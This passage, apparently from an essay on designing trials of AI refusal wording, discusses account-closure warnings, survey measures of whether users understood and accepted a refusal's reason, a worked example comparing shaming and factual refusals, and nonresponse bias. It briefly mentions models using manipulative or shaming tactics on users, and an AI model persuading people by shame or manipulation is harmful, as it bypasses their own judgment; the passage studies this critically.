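The sentence in the table tells users only that the act is illegal, so it wouldn't test the effect of fear of getting caught. A provider could test that by warning of a consequence it controls, such as "Repeated requests like this can lead us to close your account." It would have to enforce the rule equally in every group, or the trial would measure the effect of enforcement instead of wording. Some users would then lose their accounts without having seen the warning, which is defensible only if the rule is already public and easy to find.

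Companies might also misuse the results. Kireyev warns that measurements of how refusals drive users away could encourage companies to refuse less so that users stay. A company might similarly choose the wording that loses the fewest customers, even if another wording prevents more harm. Registering the main outcome before the trial and publishing every result would make such a choice easier to notice.

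### Did the user understand the reason, and do they still accept it?

A moral argument could reduce retries by shaming or confusing people, so a trial of moral reasoning needs to measure more than retries. It could compare refusals that give one factual sentence about harm, an offer to explain, or a longer argument. The provider would then invite a small random sample from each group to answer two short surveys, and survey no one else so that the questions don't affect the main results.

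The day after the refusal, the survey would ask people to explain in their own words why the model declined, and then to pick the reason from a list. Someone who was told that the request could endanger an ex-partner but remembers only that "it was against the rules" hasn't taken in the argument, even if they dropped the request.

Two weeks later, the survey would tell people that the provider had been testing wordings meant to discourage the request. It would then show them the refusal again and ask whether they think the reason it gives is a good one. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as influence that works only if the evidence holds up to the person's own scrutiny. People who still accept a reason after learning its purpose have had a chance to scrutinise it. The same study found that how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether it changed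 people's minds, so researchers can't judge the effect on users just by reading the refusals.

Researchers could calculate the share of all surveyed users who didn't retry, understood the reason and still accepted it later. Suppose 1,000 people saw a shaming refusal and 1,000 saw a factual one. After the shaming refusal, 700 didn't retry, and 200 of those understood and accepted the reason two weeks later. After the factual refusal, 660 didn't retry, and 400 of those understood and accepted the reason. Shaming would look better if researchers counted only retries, but the factual refusal would do better on the combined measure, by 40% to 20%.

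People who resented the refusal may be the least likely to answer a survey, which would make every argument look better than it was. Researchers should report how many people in each group replied, and how the results would change if everyone who didn't reply had rejected the argument. A refusal can also succeed without the user accepting the reason for it. A stalker may never agree that his ex-partner's safety is a good reason, but if the refusal stops him, it has still prevented harm.
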